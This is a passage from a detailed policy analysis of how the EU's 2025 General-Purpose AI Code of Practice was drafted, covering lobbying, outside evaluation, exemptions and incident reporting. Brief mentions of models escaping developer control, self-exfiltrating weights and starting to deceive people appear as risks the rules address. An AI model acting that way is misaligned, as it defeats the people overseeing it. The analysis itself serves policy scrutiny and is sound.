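However, the letter's signatories asked only for fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to be put on the compulsory list. They did not ask for an end to the exemption for similar models, a wider duty to report near misses, protection for staff who raise concerns internally, or unconditional publication. The safety groups that signed supported the alliance by backing a letter about other groups' main concern.

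The groups knew the chairs had limited time. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, expected little room for substantial changes, so its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) concentrated on transparency and the list of risks. Current and former members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act also wrote to Virkkunen in March about risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Nobody of comparable standing took up the whistleblower commitment, although the Ada Lovelace Institute had noticed the cut within days.

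The two changes also conflicted somewhat in substance. A longer compulsory list would have given outside assessors more to examine, including subjects such as discrimination that require different expertise from weapons or hacking, and so would have strengthened industry's argument about the shortage of assessors. That isn't a good reason to leave the risks out, but anyone who wanted both changes had to explain where the additional assessors would come from.

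### The dispute over access to the drafters

Civil society groups had long wanted their own workshop. They got one on 24 March, six days before comments closed on the last public draft. BEUC thanked the chairs for it and praised their openness. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 was more critical. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, she said that providers had had many workshops and that civil society had one at the end, "when they told us there would only be minor changes possible".

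On 30 April, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, and the German group LobbyControl published an investigation based on leaked lobby papers and interviews with insiders, many of them anonymous. The AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations to take part, but only model providers could attend the dedicated workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees. The investigation's sources said the other participants did not receive minutes of those workshops, despite a commitment to share them.

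In the ordinary meetings, participants submitted questions in advance on an online platform, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could react to speakers only with emojis. They sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before seeing the document under discussion. Reporters Without Borders left the process, while other groups stayed because they feared the text would get worse without them.

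Google, by contrast, had complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain called the arrangement something of a compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society.

The Commission rejected the accusation. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and insisted that all participants had had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement, when the third draft came out, that it would offer dedicated workshops to providers and representatives of the member states.

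Unequal access doesn't prove that providers got what they wanted. The investigation's best evidence that they did concerns the list of risks. Microsoft and Google asked, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional item on that list, and the third draft made it one. The drafters gave a legal reason for the change, which may have been their real one. Providers had also asked for outside assessment to be optional, but the third draft made that duty stricter. One non-profit representative told the researchers that industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

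In June, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl made a related complaint to the European Ombudsman about the outside consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that one of them, Wavestone, had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the consultants reviewed or summarised participants' written comments, so their neutrality mattered, but the investigation contains no evidence that they distorted anything. The researchers consulted Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, who thought the ties could be a political problem but did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

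### The missed deadline and the last weeks

The third draft came about a month late. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, noted that it had been due in mid-February. By late April the Commission would not say whether the final text would meet the legal deadline of 2 May. One of its consultation documents gave May or June as the date, while the AI Office told participants by email to expect the Code "ahead of August 2025".

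The American government had meanwhile sent the Commission a letter criticising the Code. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, attributed the delay partly to growing criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. Risto Uuk, head of EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, had already told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission's efforts to be friendly to business were "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech".

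Experts from the working groups also described a distinct lack of transparency in the final months, starting around the third draft, according to Torchio and Goodger. They still thought the Commission had mostly managed the process skilfully. Torchio and Goodger thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for contributing to their review, so it is not entirely separate from the campaign.

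On 25 June, more than 40 academics and civil society organisations wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They called for mandatory third-party testing and for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, according to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*. They also warned that major providers had "drastically scaled back" transparency and the rigour of their safety tests. Like Soder and Oueslati, they argued that a weaker Code would shift the burden to start-ups and other small firms. Catelijne Muller, the president of ALLAI, also signed, and in ALLAI's *Open Letter* she compared companies that could not innovate within the rules to a carmaker who could not build a car with brakes.

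Five days later, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and given them exclusive access to the latest version of the text. In their view, some in the EU had come to judge the Code by how many large companies signed it, which let those companies bargain with their signatures. Meta had announced in February, months before the final text existed, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission to adopt the Code without the companies' signatures if necessary, perhaps in a stricter version, though Ebers's objection would have fully applied to that step.

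The Commission scheduled workshops for 2 and 3 July to present the final Code and persuade companies to sign. On the second day, the chief executives of nearly 50 large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the AI Act, including obligations for general-purpose models. The delay would have postponed the duties the Code was meant to explain, so it threatened the safety groups' demands more than any change to the Code's wording did. The Commission declined to postpone the Act at that stage, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*, and published the Code a week later.

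## Outside assessment in the final text of July 2025

The final Code requires outside testing before release, with two exemptions. Microsoft and other providers had asked for such testing to be optional, and the drafters again refused. But they loosened the main exemption. It now applies to one risk at a time and allows small gains in capability, so companies can use it more often than under the third draft.

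*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, moves outside assessment from a Commitment of its own to Appendix 3.5. The move does not weaken it, because Measure 3.2 commits Signatories to evaluate their models as Appendix 3 specifies. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a law firm's guide to the final text, describes the cut from 16 safety commitments to ten as consolidation, with technical content moving to annexes.

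More importantly, the final text's wording narrows the role of outsiders. Under the second draft, they would "conduct relevant parts of risk assessment". Under the final text, they conduct "model evaluations", which the glossary defines as one technique within risk assessment. Outsiders therefore test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold up, but they do not check whether the company has listed the right risks, how it turned test results into an estimate of harm, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. CDT Europe's complaint that nobody would look for risks the company had missed still applies.

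The drafters also cut back the role of civil society in open-ended testing. The third draft would have required companies to include civil society and academics where this testing was necessary. The final text still requires open-ended testing but no longer requires companies to include either group. It mentions civil society in a recital on cooperation and in a list of example methods for monitoring a model after release.

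### The rule and its two exceptions

A company works through Appendix 3.5 separately for each systemic risk. It always has to examine the third draft's four compulsory risks, from cyber offence to loss of control, plus any other systemic risk it has identified. For each one, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The company's own staff evaluate the model.
2. The company checks whether the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model with regard to this risk. If it is, the company needs no outside evaluator for the risk.
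3. If it is not, the company searches early for a qualified independent evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifies any evaluator it identifies.
4. If the search succeeds, the evaluator tests the model in addition to the company's staff.
5. If the search fails, the company may rely on its own tests, but it has to take the missing outside test into account as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

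The final text's example is a search of twenty business days, or four weeks, which is the length interface had proposed and twice that of the third draft's example. It is still only an example, so a company could defend a different kind of search.

Measure 4.1 requires a company to add a safety margin when it judges whether a model's risk is acceptable. Suppose a company accepts the cyber risk of any model that completes fewer than 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and its staff measure 24%. If outsiders had confirmed the result, the company might add a margin of 4 points, reach 28% and release the model. Without an outside test, it might double the margin to 8 points and reach 32%, in which case it would have to add safeguards or hold the model back.

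This could give companies a reason to find an evaluator. But the Code requires only an "appropriate" margin, with no figure, and the company also sets the limit. A company that wanted to release the model could choose a margin of 5 points and stay under 30%.

The duty can apply again after release. A company must repeat the full risk assessment when it has reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds. It must also do this at least every six months for its most capable models, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is due in less than a month, or the model is similarly safe for every risk. The company can reuse earlier tests that are still appropriate, so new outside testing is likely only after a substantial change.

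### When a model counts as similar

Appendix 2 sets conditions for both models in the comparison. An older model can serve as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk process with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- The company can see enough of its architecture, capabilities, safeguards and other characteristics. The Code assumes this for the company's own models and for any model where the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
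- The company has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must also meet three conditions. The company must foresee no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company must also have no reason, including any known difference between the two models, to expect a material increase in the risk. Where it is unsure, for example because it knows little about the reference model, it must leave a wide enough safety margin.

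These conditions are looser than those in the third draft:

| Condition | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the exemption | The whole model | One systemic risk at a time |
| Older models that can be a reference without going through the Code's process | On the market before 2 May 2025 | On the market before 10 July 2025 |
| Flaws in the reference model | No known material safety or security flaws | No reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable |
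| Benchmark scores | No higher than the reference model's | The same, but the company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk |
| New capabilities, modalities or tools | Rule out the exemption | Rule it out only if the company could foresee a material increase in the risk |

The change of scope would have helped the company in the earlier example, whose new model could find and exploit software flaws. Outsiders must still test the model's hacking ability, but the company can now skip outside tests for biological weapons if the model is no more dangerous in that respect than its predecessor. This is a sensible use of scarce evaluators, provided the company judges correctly which risks the new ability affects, since hacking skills might also help a model escape its developer's control.

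The later cut-off date had a larger effect in the short run. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs name OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market when the Code came out. Each developer could use its own model as a reference even though that model had not gone through the Code's process. The concession matters less over time, because a company cannot easily argue that a much more capable model is similar to one from mid-2025.

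The allowance for minor gains could last longer, because a company might release a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and use each one as the reference for the next. Each gain could be minor even if the last model was far more capable than the first. Appendix 2 does not explicitly prevent this or require outsiders to have tested any model in the series. The AI Office could notice the cumulative change by comparing the reports, and object that the company had reasonable grounds to expect more risk.

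A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if new evidence shows that it was dangerous all along. The company then has six months to find another reference for the newer model or complete the tests it skipped. The newer model can stay on the market during that time, but the company may have to update its Model Report sooner if its case for the newer model's safety no longer holds.

### Who may test, and what they receive

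The glossary's definition of "independent external" is close to the third draft's. An evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the Signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates, and must reach its conclusions free from the Signatory's control. The definition probably allows a fee, since otherwise few commercial firms could do the work, but it does not specify how much income from one company counts as financial dependence.

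An evaluator must have significant expertise in the particular risk, skill and experience in testing models, and adequate information security. An evaluator that needs to see confidential business information must also have agreed to protect it. The company decides whether a candidate meets these criteria. The final text includes neither the second draft's provision for the AI Office to recognise assessors in advance nor the accreditation scheme that interface wanted the office to run.

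Once a company has chosen an evaluator, Appendix 3.4 entitles the evaluator to much the same working conditions as the company's own testers:

- **Access.** This can include the model's internal activations and its chains of thought, which are the written reasoning steps a model produces before it answers. It also covers the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model.
- **Information.** Evaluators receive the model's specifications, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results, as appropriate for the risk and the method.
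- **Time.** The Code still gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods.
- **Resources.** Evaluators get enough computing power, and engineers who can help them find out whether a low score reflects a software bug or a refusal instead of a lack of ability.

Companies must take security into account when they grant deeper access, and may run background checks on people who could reach the unreleased weights. The final text drops the third draft's instruction to give the lowest level of access that still allowed rigorous work. Companies must not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. Otherwise, a company could record the questions and prepare its next model for them.

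However, the company and its evaluators may disagree about what counts as "adequate" access, and the company is in a strong position if they do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for stricter outside audits of AI companies, observes that developers have substantial contractual leverage when they set the terms of an evaluation. An evaluator that insists on better access before release can lose the job. The second draft included an explicit promise that the company would not retaliate against evaluators for what they found before release, but the final Code does not.

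### Testing after release

Measure 3.5 covers outside testing of models already on the market. A company has to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought of both where they exist. It can do this through an API, on its own premises or hardware, or by publishing the weights. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too, again separately for each risk.

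As in the third draft, the company chooses the evaluators and publishes its criteria for choosing them. It may use their results only to assess and limit systemic risk, and may not train its models on their tests without permission.

The Measure also keeps the safe harbour for evaluators who test the model and publish what they find, as long as they meet five conditions:

1. They do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability, unless they have permission.
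2. They do not deliberately access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what they need, do not share it, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
3. They do not deliberately use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety and security.
4. They do not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others. Announcing publication under an agreed policy and timetable does not count as a threat.
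5. They follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

Under the fifth condition, the company cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings, unless a longer period is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the risk. The third draft set the limit at 30 days.

The conditions are reasonable, and most good-faith researchers could meet them without changing how they work. The coverage is weaker, because "the independent external evaluators" most naturally means those the company has selected. A student who finds a dangerous flaw through an ordinary paid account might have no protection. "Adequate number" is also vague enough that a company could choose a few friendly laboratories.

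### What reaches the AI Office

The AI Office learns about outside testing mainly from the Model Report, where a company has to provide:

- any available reports from evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow and without taking control of publication away from the evaluators
- its reasons for choosing the evaluator
- a description of the access and resources the evaluator received, unless the evaluator sends this to the AI Office directly
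- an account of whether and how the evaluator's input informed the decision to release the model
- a justification of how both models meet the conditions, if the company relies on a similar model
- a justification for having no outside evaluator, if none took part

Measure 7.4 requires the last item only if no outside evaluator took part in testing the model. On a literal reading, a company that found an evaluator for cyber offence but not one for biological weapons would not have to explain its search for the latter. The AI Office could still ask, because companies must keep records of their key decisions.

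Under Measure 7.7, the company gives the AI Office the full report by the time the model goes on the market. The company may redact the report only on national security law grounds. It may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must then send an interim report without delay. The interim report covers the reasons for release and any major changes to the risk landscape, but need not include the evaluators' reports or the detailed comparison with a reference model. The AI Office might therefore know on release day that outsiders had tested a model, but not read their findings until three weeks later.

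### A release from August to December 2025

An invented company shows how the deadlines fit together. It signed the Code in the summer of 2025 and plans to release a new flagship model on Monday 3 November. The model can work unattended for hours with access to a computer, which the company's previous model could not. The company concludes that this could materially increase the risk of cyberattacks and looks for an outside evaluator. Leaving public holidays aside, its calendar is as follows:

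| Date | Event | Where the timing comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | The company notifies the Commission that the model will pass the computing threshold | Article 52(1) of the AI Act |
| 11 August to 5 September | A public call for evaluators is open | The Code's example of 20 business days |
| 1 September | Last day to approve the Framework, which also has to be ready two weeks before release | Four weeks after the notification |
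| 8 September | Last day to send the Framework to the AI Office | Five business days after approval |
| 8 to 19 September | The company and the evaluator agree a contract and complete security checks | The company's choice |
| 22 September to 17 October | The evaluator tests the model | The Code's example of 20 business days |
| 20 to 31 October | The company considers the results and decides whether the risks are acceptable | The company's choice |
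| 3 November | The model goes on the market and the Model Report is due | Measure 7.7 |
| 24 November | The Model Report is due if the company uses the grace period | 15 business days after release |

The process takes 12 weeks from opening the call to the release. The search and testing take eight of those weeks. A company with a standing arrangement could skip the call and most of the contract work.

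Suppose a university team with access under Measure 3.5 then finds a way around the model's safeguards and tells the company on 10 November. The company can normally delay publication only until 22 December. It must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report by early May 2026, unless one of the exceptions applies.

If the evaluator warned in October that the model was too dangerous to release, the company would have to consider the warning, because it may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. However, the company makes that judgement itself. The AI Office would have seen the Framework in September, but the Code would not require the company to send the Office the test results before 3 November.

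### How the same model could avoid outside testing

The company could also have reached the opposite conclusion about the same model. Its previous flagship went on sale in June 2025, a few weeks before the Code was published, and no one outside the company had tested it. That flagship still qualifies as a reference model if the company has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

On a quick hacking benchmark, the old model solves 40 tasks out of 100 and the new one solves 43. The company calls this a minor gain that does not materially increase the risk. It also argues that the new model's ability to work unattended for hours makes it more convenient but creates no new way to carry out an attack. If both arguments hold, the company needs no outside test for cyber offence. If it can make a similar case for every other risk, no outsider has to test the model before release, and none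 gets access to it afterwards.

The argument is weak, because a model that can run an attack for hours without a human clearly differs from one that can't. A quick benchmark of short tasks might miss the difference. But the AI Office might not read the comparison until 24 November, three weeks after the release. Formal enforcement could not begin until August 2026, so in 2025 the Office could have asked the company to reconsider but could not have fined it. The third draft would have ruled out this route, because the new model scores higher and has an additional capability.

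The other way to avoid outside testing is to search for assessors and find none. A call open from 11 August to 5 September falls in the European holiday season, and the good candidates may already have work. The company could offer a short contract with strict confidentiality terms, reject the remaining applicants as unqualified and rely on its own tests. It would have to justify this in the Model Report and allow for the added uncertainty. If its own result was far enough below its limit, even an honest allowance would not change the decision.

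A company would take some risk by stretching either exception, because it has to give its reasons in writing to its supervisory body, and under the Code Signatories are to interpret every Measure in light of the purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The exceptions are therefore most useful to a company with a doubtful but arguable case.

### What the safety groups got

The final text kept most of what the safety groups had asked for on outside assessment. Outside testing before release is still the default, and a company cannot skip it because it is confident in its own staff. The text sets detailed terms for access, and evaluators can use the model version with the fewest safeguards both before and after release.

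Two changes since March strengthened the duty. The search given as an example of an adequate one is now twice as long, and the third draft's start date of 2 November 2025 was removed. The duty therefore has no grace period of its own, although the Commission's general leniency towards signatories in the first year had much the same effect. The looser similarity test weakened the duty more than these changes strengthened it. Because the provider also judges similarity and chooses the evaluator, it still has considerable influence over whether an outside test takes place.

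The Code omits some measures that would have made the duty harder to avoid. The most important is probably accreditation. If the AI Office kept a list of approved evaluators, a company could not easily reject all of them as unqualified, and evaluators would depend less on the goodwill of the companies they test. The Code does not prevent the office from creating such a list later, and doing so would not require changing the AI Act.

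The AI Office also has no power under the Code to approve a model before release. The drafters had tried since December 2024 to reassure providers that they would not need such approval, and a voluntary code was probably the wrong place to require it. A weaker rule, requiring companies to submit the Model Report two weeks before release, as the second draft encouraged, would at least have given the office time to object.

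The final text also doesn't require an outsider to check the Framework, where a company defines how much risk it will accept. The company reviews its own Framework at least once a year. Measure 8.1 mentions outside assurance of a company's risk management "as appropriate", and Appendix 4.5 calls for outside security reviews if the company lacks the expertise. The first draft had listed the Framework among the things that independent experts might review. If a company sets its limit at 30% of a set of hacking tasks, an evaluator can report that a model completes 28% of them, but nobody outside the company has to assess whether 30% is a sensible limit.

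### Verdicts on the final rules

Commentators disagreed about how often outside evaluation would be required. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), from the law firm DLA Piper, concludes that it is mandatory "in most circumstances", despite earlier discussions about removing the requirement. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) says that companies have to conduct it only "under specific circumstances". Soder had co-written the proposal for outside assessment by default, and Prović worked at the AI Office.

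Most new flagship models should need an outside test for at least some risks, but many other models will not. In *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, gives the example of a developer that trains a large, a medium and a small model together, as Anthropic does with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little extra to do for them. Campos calls the exemption "pretty broad ranging" but presents it as a way to concentrate effort on the most capable models. That is a fair defence when outsiders have tested the largest model, but it does not cover cases where they have not.

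AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), an article by Henry Papadatos, appeared two days after the Code and is the most favorable of the early assessments. Papadatos writes that the requirement addresses longstanding concerns about companies "grading their own homework". But the article quotes the rule only up to the word "unless" and never mentions the exceptions, which makes the duty look firmer than it is. Papadatos is more critical of the Code's scope, pointing out that it excludes models a company uses only internally, although they are a significant source of the risk of losing control of AI. An outside test shortly before release would come too late to address that risk.

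Campos expected outside reports to give evaluators more bargaining power with developers. Evaluators have had little, he argued, because a developer can stop working with anyone who is too critical, so they ask for little and avoid giving offence. He thought the Code would ease the problem without solving it, and that governments would finally see evaluators' "unfiltered opinions". The first prediction is plausible, but the second is too optimistic because Measure 7.4 lets confidentiality agreements limit what goes into the Model Report. Papadatos thanks Campos for comments on his article, so their two favourable assessments are not fully independent of each other.

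The most direct criticism came from ALLAI, which had taken part in the working groups. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) welcomes the requirement but calls the exceptions problematic, because models with similar architectures can pose different risks depending on how, where and by whom they are used. The similarity test partly addresses this, since a company must also rule out materially different ways of causing harm. ALLAI's objection is stronger against the light-weight benchmarks, which measure a model in isolation. ALLAI gives no separate reason for opposing the exception for a failed search.

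ALLAI also complains that the Code requires no model-specific reporting before deployment. This contradicts ALLAI's correct description of the Model Report earlier in the same paper. ALLAI could justifiably complain that the Code does not require that the AI Office receive the report early enough to react.

WITNESS, which had asked for third-party assessment by default, welcomed the acknowledgement that external evaluation is necessary. The legal scholar Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, called the access for external evaluators "a controversial provision" without taking a side. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, judged the chapter as a whole significantly more rigorous than current best practice. It noted that companies still decide how much risk is acceptable, but thought it helped that they must set the limit in advance.

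*Frontier AI Auditing* describes the Code as an emerging force for more consistent outside evaluation, but warns that the small number of qualified evaluators may limit its effect. In a shortage, more companies would use the exception for a failed search, and the AI Office would have to distinguish those that could not find an evaluator from those that did not try hard enough. It would also have to check claims of similarity for many models. Soder and Prović put the number of models above the computing threshold at about 33 in July 2025, and doubted whether the office yet had the technical staff to scrutinise well-resourced companies. The chairs and vice-chairs wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and recommended that it hire as the UK's AI Security Institute does, with higher pay and its own recruiters.

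## Serious-incident reporting in the final text

The final Code keeps the third draft's reporting deadlines almost unchanged, so the private redrafting weakened this demand less than the demand for outside assessment. Samwald and colleagues set out the rules in Commitment 9, which also requires companies to look harder for incidents and keep their records for longer. The main loss since the first draft is that a near miss alone no longer requires a report.

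### Finding incidents

Measure 9.1 requires companies to review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. The second draft said only that they "may" do this. Measure 9.1 also requires them to "consider" the methods that the Code lists for monitoring a model after release.

Companies must also help users, firms that modify the model or build on it, and other third parties report incidents to the company or to the authorities. Companies do this by telling these parties about direct reporting channels, "if available". That qualifier weakens the duty, because the Measure does not require anyone to set up a channel. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which uses Commitment 9 as an indicator for comparing AI companies, generously describes the duty as enabling reports "through clear channels".

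### What a report contains

Measure 9.2 lists nine items that a company must record and report:

1. when the incident started and ended, at least approximately
2. the harm, and the victim or affected group
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. the model involved
5. the material that shows the model's involvement
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
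8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs, and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around
9. any patterns from monitoring after release that are probably connected to the incident, such as data on near misses

The first report only has to include the first seven items. A company reports to the best of its knowledge and notes what it does not yet know. It may redact a report only where other EU law requires it, so commercial sensitivity alone does not justify a redaction.

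The second draft had a similar list, but it did not explicitly include the victims or connected patterns. It also let companies reuse a report they had already made under another law, such as NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. Commitment 9 has no such provision, so a company that suffers a cyberattack may have to write two reports.

### The deadlines

Measure 9.3 sets the date of the first report by the kind of harm:

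| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

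A company may miss these limits only "in exceptional circumstances". It must report if it has established, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model contributed to the harm.

The reporting period starts on the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. Article 73 of the EU AI Act is stricter for high-risk systems, because its ten-day limit for reporting a death starts on the day the company learns of the incident. The later start is reasonable for a model's provider, which might read about a death weeks before anyone connects it with the model. But it also gives the provider some reason to avoid finding out whether its model was involved, although Measure 9.2 requires it to investigate the causes of serious incidents.

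Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days of resolution. The glossary defines an incident as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks, so a company that took no such measures would have to keep sending updates. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the company can cover them in its report on the first.

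Under Measure 9.4, companies keep the documentation for at least five years from its date or from the date of the incident, whichever is later.

### An invented attack on a water utility

Suppose a software firm sells a coding assistant that can run on either of two models from competing companies. On Monday 2 March 2026, criminals use the assistant to break into a water utility and destroy the equipment that controls its pumps. A dialysis patient dies the next day because the local hospital has no water.

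One of the two model companies reads about the attack on 4 March but has no reason to connect it with its own model. On 9 March, the utility's investigators send the company the malicious code. Its engineers think their model probably wrote it, though they cannot rule out the competitor's. The calendar is then as follows:

| Date | Event or duty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | No deadline starts | The company does not suspect its model |
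| 9 March | The deadlines start | It now suspects its model with reasonable likelihood |
| 11 March | First report due on the water supply | 2 days |
| 14 March | First report due on the cyberattack | 5 days |
| 19 March | First report due on the death | 10 days |
| 20 March | The assistant's logs confirm that the company's model wrote the code | |
| 8 April and 6 May | Updates due, if the first report went in on 11 March | Every four weeks |
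| 18 May | The company finishes its new safeguards, which resolves the incident | Glossary definition |
| 17 July | Final report due | 60 days after resolution |
| 17 July 2031 | The company may delete the final report, if it is dated 17 July 2026 | Five years |

In practice, the company would probably send one report on 11 March that covered all three harms.

9 March is the better reading of the start date, though it is open to argument. Measure 9.3 requires a report on suspicion, but the deadline runs from when the company becomes "aware of the involvement" of its model. A company lawyer could say that this happened only on 20 March, which would move the first deadline to 22 March. But a report based on suspicion alone would then have no deadline.

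The company could also dispute the incident's category. If the utility had replaced the equipment within a week, the disruption might not count as irreversible, and the earliest deadline would be the five-day one on 14 March. That date is a Saturday, but it seems to count because the Measure refers to "days", while other parts of the Code specify business days.

If the logs had instead pointed to the competitor's model, the first company would have reported an incident in which it had no part. The Code has no procedure for withdrawing a report, but the company could explain the mistake in an update. A recital also keeps the second draft's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an article by the law firm act legal, compares this with the EU's data protection rules, under which notifying a breach does not automatically lead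 to sanctions. It adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

### What changed from the earlier drafts

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | "without undue delay" | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 2 to 15 days |
| Breaches of fundamental-rights law | Not on the list of incidents to focus on finding | 15 days | 15 days |
| Model's role only suspected | No report until the company confirms it | Depends on the kind of harm | Report if the suspicion is reasonably likely |
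| Near misses | Reporting "encouraged" | Known similar cases go into the report on an incident | An example of supporting data in such a report |
| Record keeping | 12 months | 36 months | 5 years |

The longer record-keeping period matters because, under the 12-month rule, a company could have deleted its records of an August 2025 incident in August 2026, just as the AI Office gained the power to demand them. Some harms, such as illegal discrimination, also take years to become visible.

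The final text's single test for suspicion is mostly a gain for the safety groups, because the drafters rejected Microsoft's request that companies report only confirmed incidents. For deaths, however, the third draft required a report as soon as a company suspected its model was involved, while the final text requires suspicion with "reasonable likelihood".

The final text weakened the third draft in a few other ways. The third draft set a ten-day limit for reporting any grave harm to a person's physical integrity. The final text applies that limit only to deaths, so a company has 15 days to report that someone was left paralysed. The deadlines no longer include an instruction to report immediately, although the general promise to avoid undue delay remains.

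The wording on stolen weights also became more awkward. In the third draft, the five-day deadline ran from when the company learned of the breach. In the final text, it runs from when the company learns of the model's "involvement", an odd word for a model that thieves have copied. The glossary's definition of exfiltration includes access by "an unauthorised actor", so the drafters evidently meant to cover ordinary theft.

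The Code allows 15 days to report a rights breach, however many people are affected. This is fairly lenient compared with Article 73, which gives providers of high-risk systems only two days to report a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach that harms people in several member states.

### Near misses

Commitment 9 mentions near misses only in the ninth item, as one example of a pattern connected to an incident. A company could therefore leave out a single similar case that it did not regard as part of a pattern, which the third draft did not allow. The first report also does not have to include anything under this item.

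Near misses matter more elsewhere in the Code. Companies use them, among other information, to identify systemic risks, and may have to reassess their Frameworks after a sufficiently alarming one. Measure 7.6 also gives near misses as an example of what might undermine a company's case that a model's risks are acceptable. If one does, the company has to update the Model Report and send it to the AI Office within five business days of approving the update.

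If the utility's firewall had stopped the attack in the water example, the AI company would not have had to file an incident report. It would still have had to update its Model Report if the attempt showed that the model was much better at hacking than its tests had suggested, and the AI Office could have learned of the danger that way. But the Code requires that update only within "a reasonable amount of time", and the company first judges whether its case for the model's safety still holds. A duty to report serious near misses directly would have informed the AI Office sooner and been harder to avoid.

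### What the safety groups wanted beyond this

Direct reporting by outsiders is the best documented of the further requests. The final text only partly meets ALLAI's request for a formal public channel, because companies have to tell people about reporting channels but don't have to create them, and the requirement covers only information about serious incidents. A user who notices that a model has started to deceive people, ALLAI's own example, may not have a serious incident to report. *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI's review of the final text, does not list incident reporting among its complaints.

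None of the safety groups appears to have publicly asked for mandatory near-miss reports or a public incident register during the drafting. The first draft included a duty to report near misses. Industry objected to it in writing, and the safety groups apparently did not defend it in public, so it is hard to say how much they cared about losing it.

The Code doesn't create a public register of incidents. The AI Act keeps reports to the AI Office confidential, so other developers may not learn when a competitor's safeguards fail in a way theirs could too. Companies have to read public incident databases but don't have to add to them. Publishing short summaries after the company has fixed the problem would avoid most of the risk of helping attackers.

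Later work has looked more at the institutions that receive reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries to set out the choices in designing a US reporting system, including who may report, whether they can do so anonymously and what happens afterwards. The Future Society (2026) reports on closed-door discussions at its Athens Roundtable about the institutions and infrastructure needed to prevent and prepare for serious AI incidents. Commitment 9 covers little of this because the Code binds only its Signatories and does not govern what the AI Office does with a report.

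### Why there was less resistance

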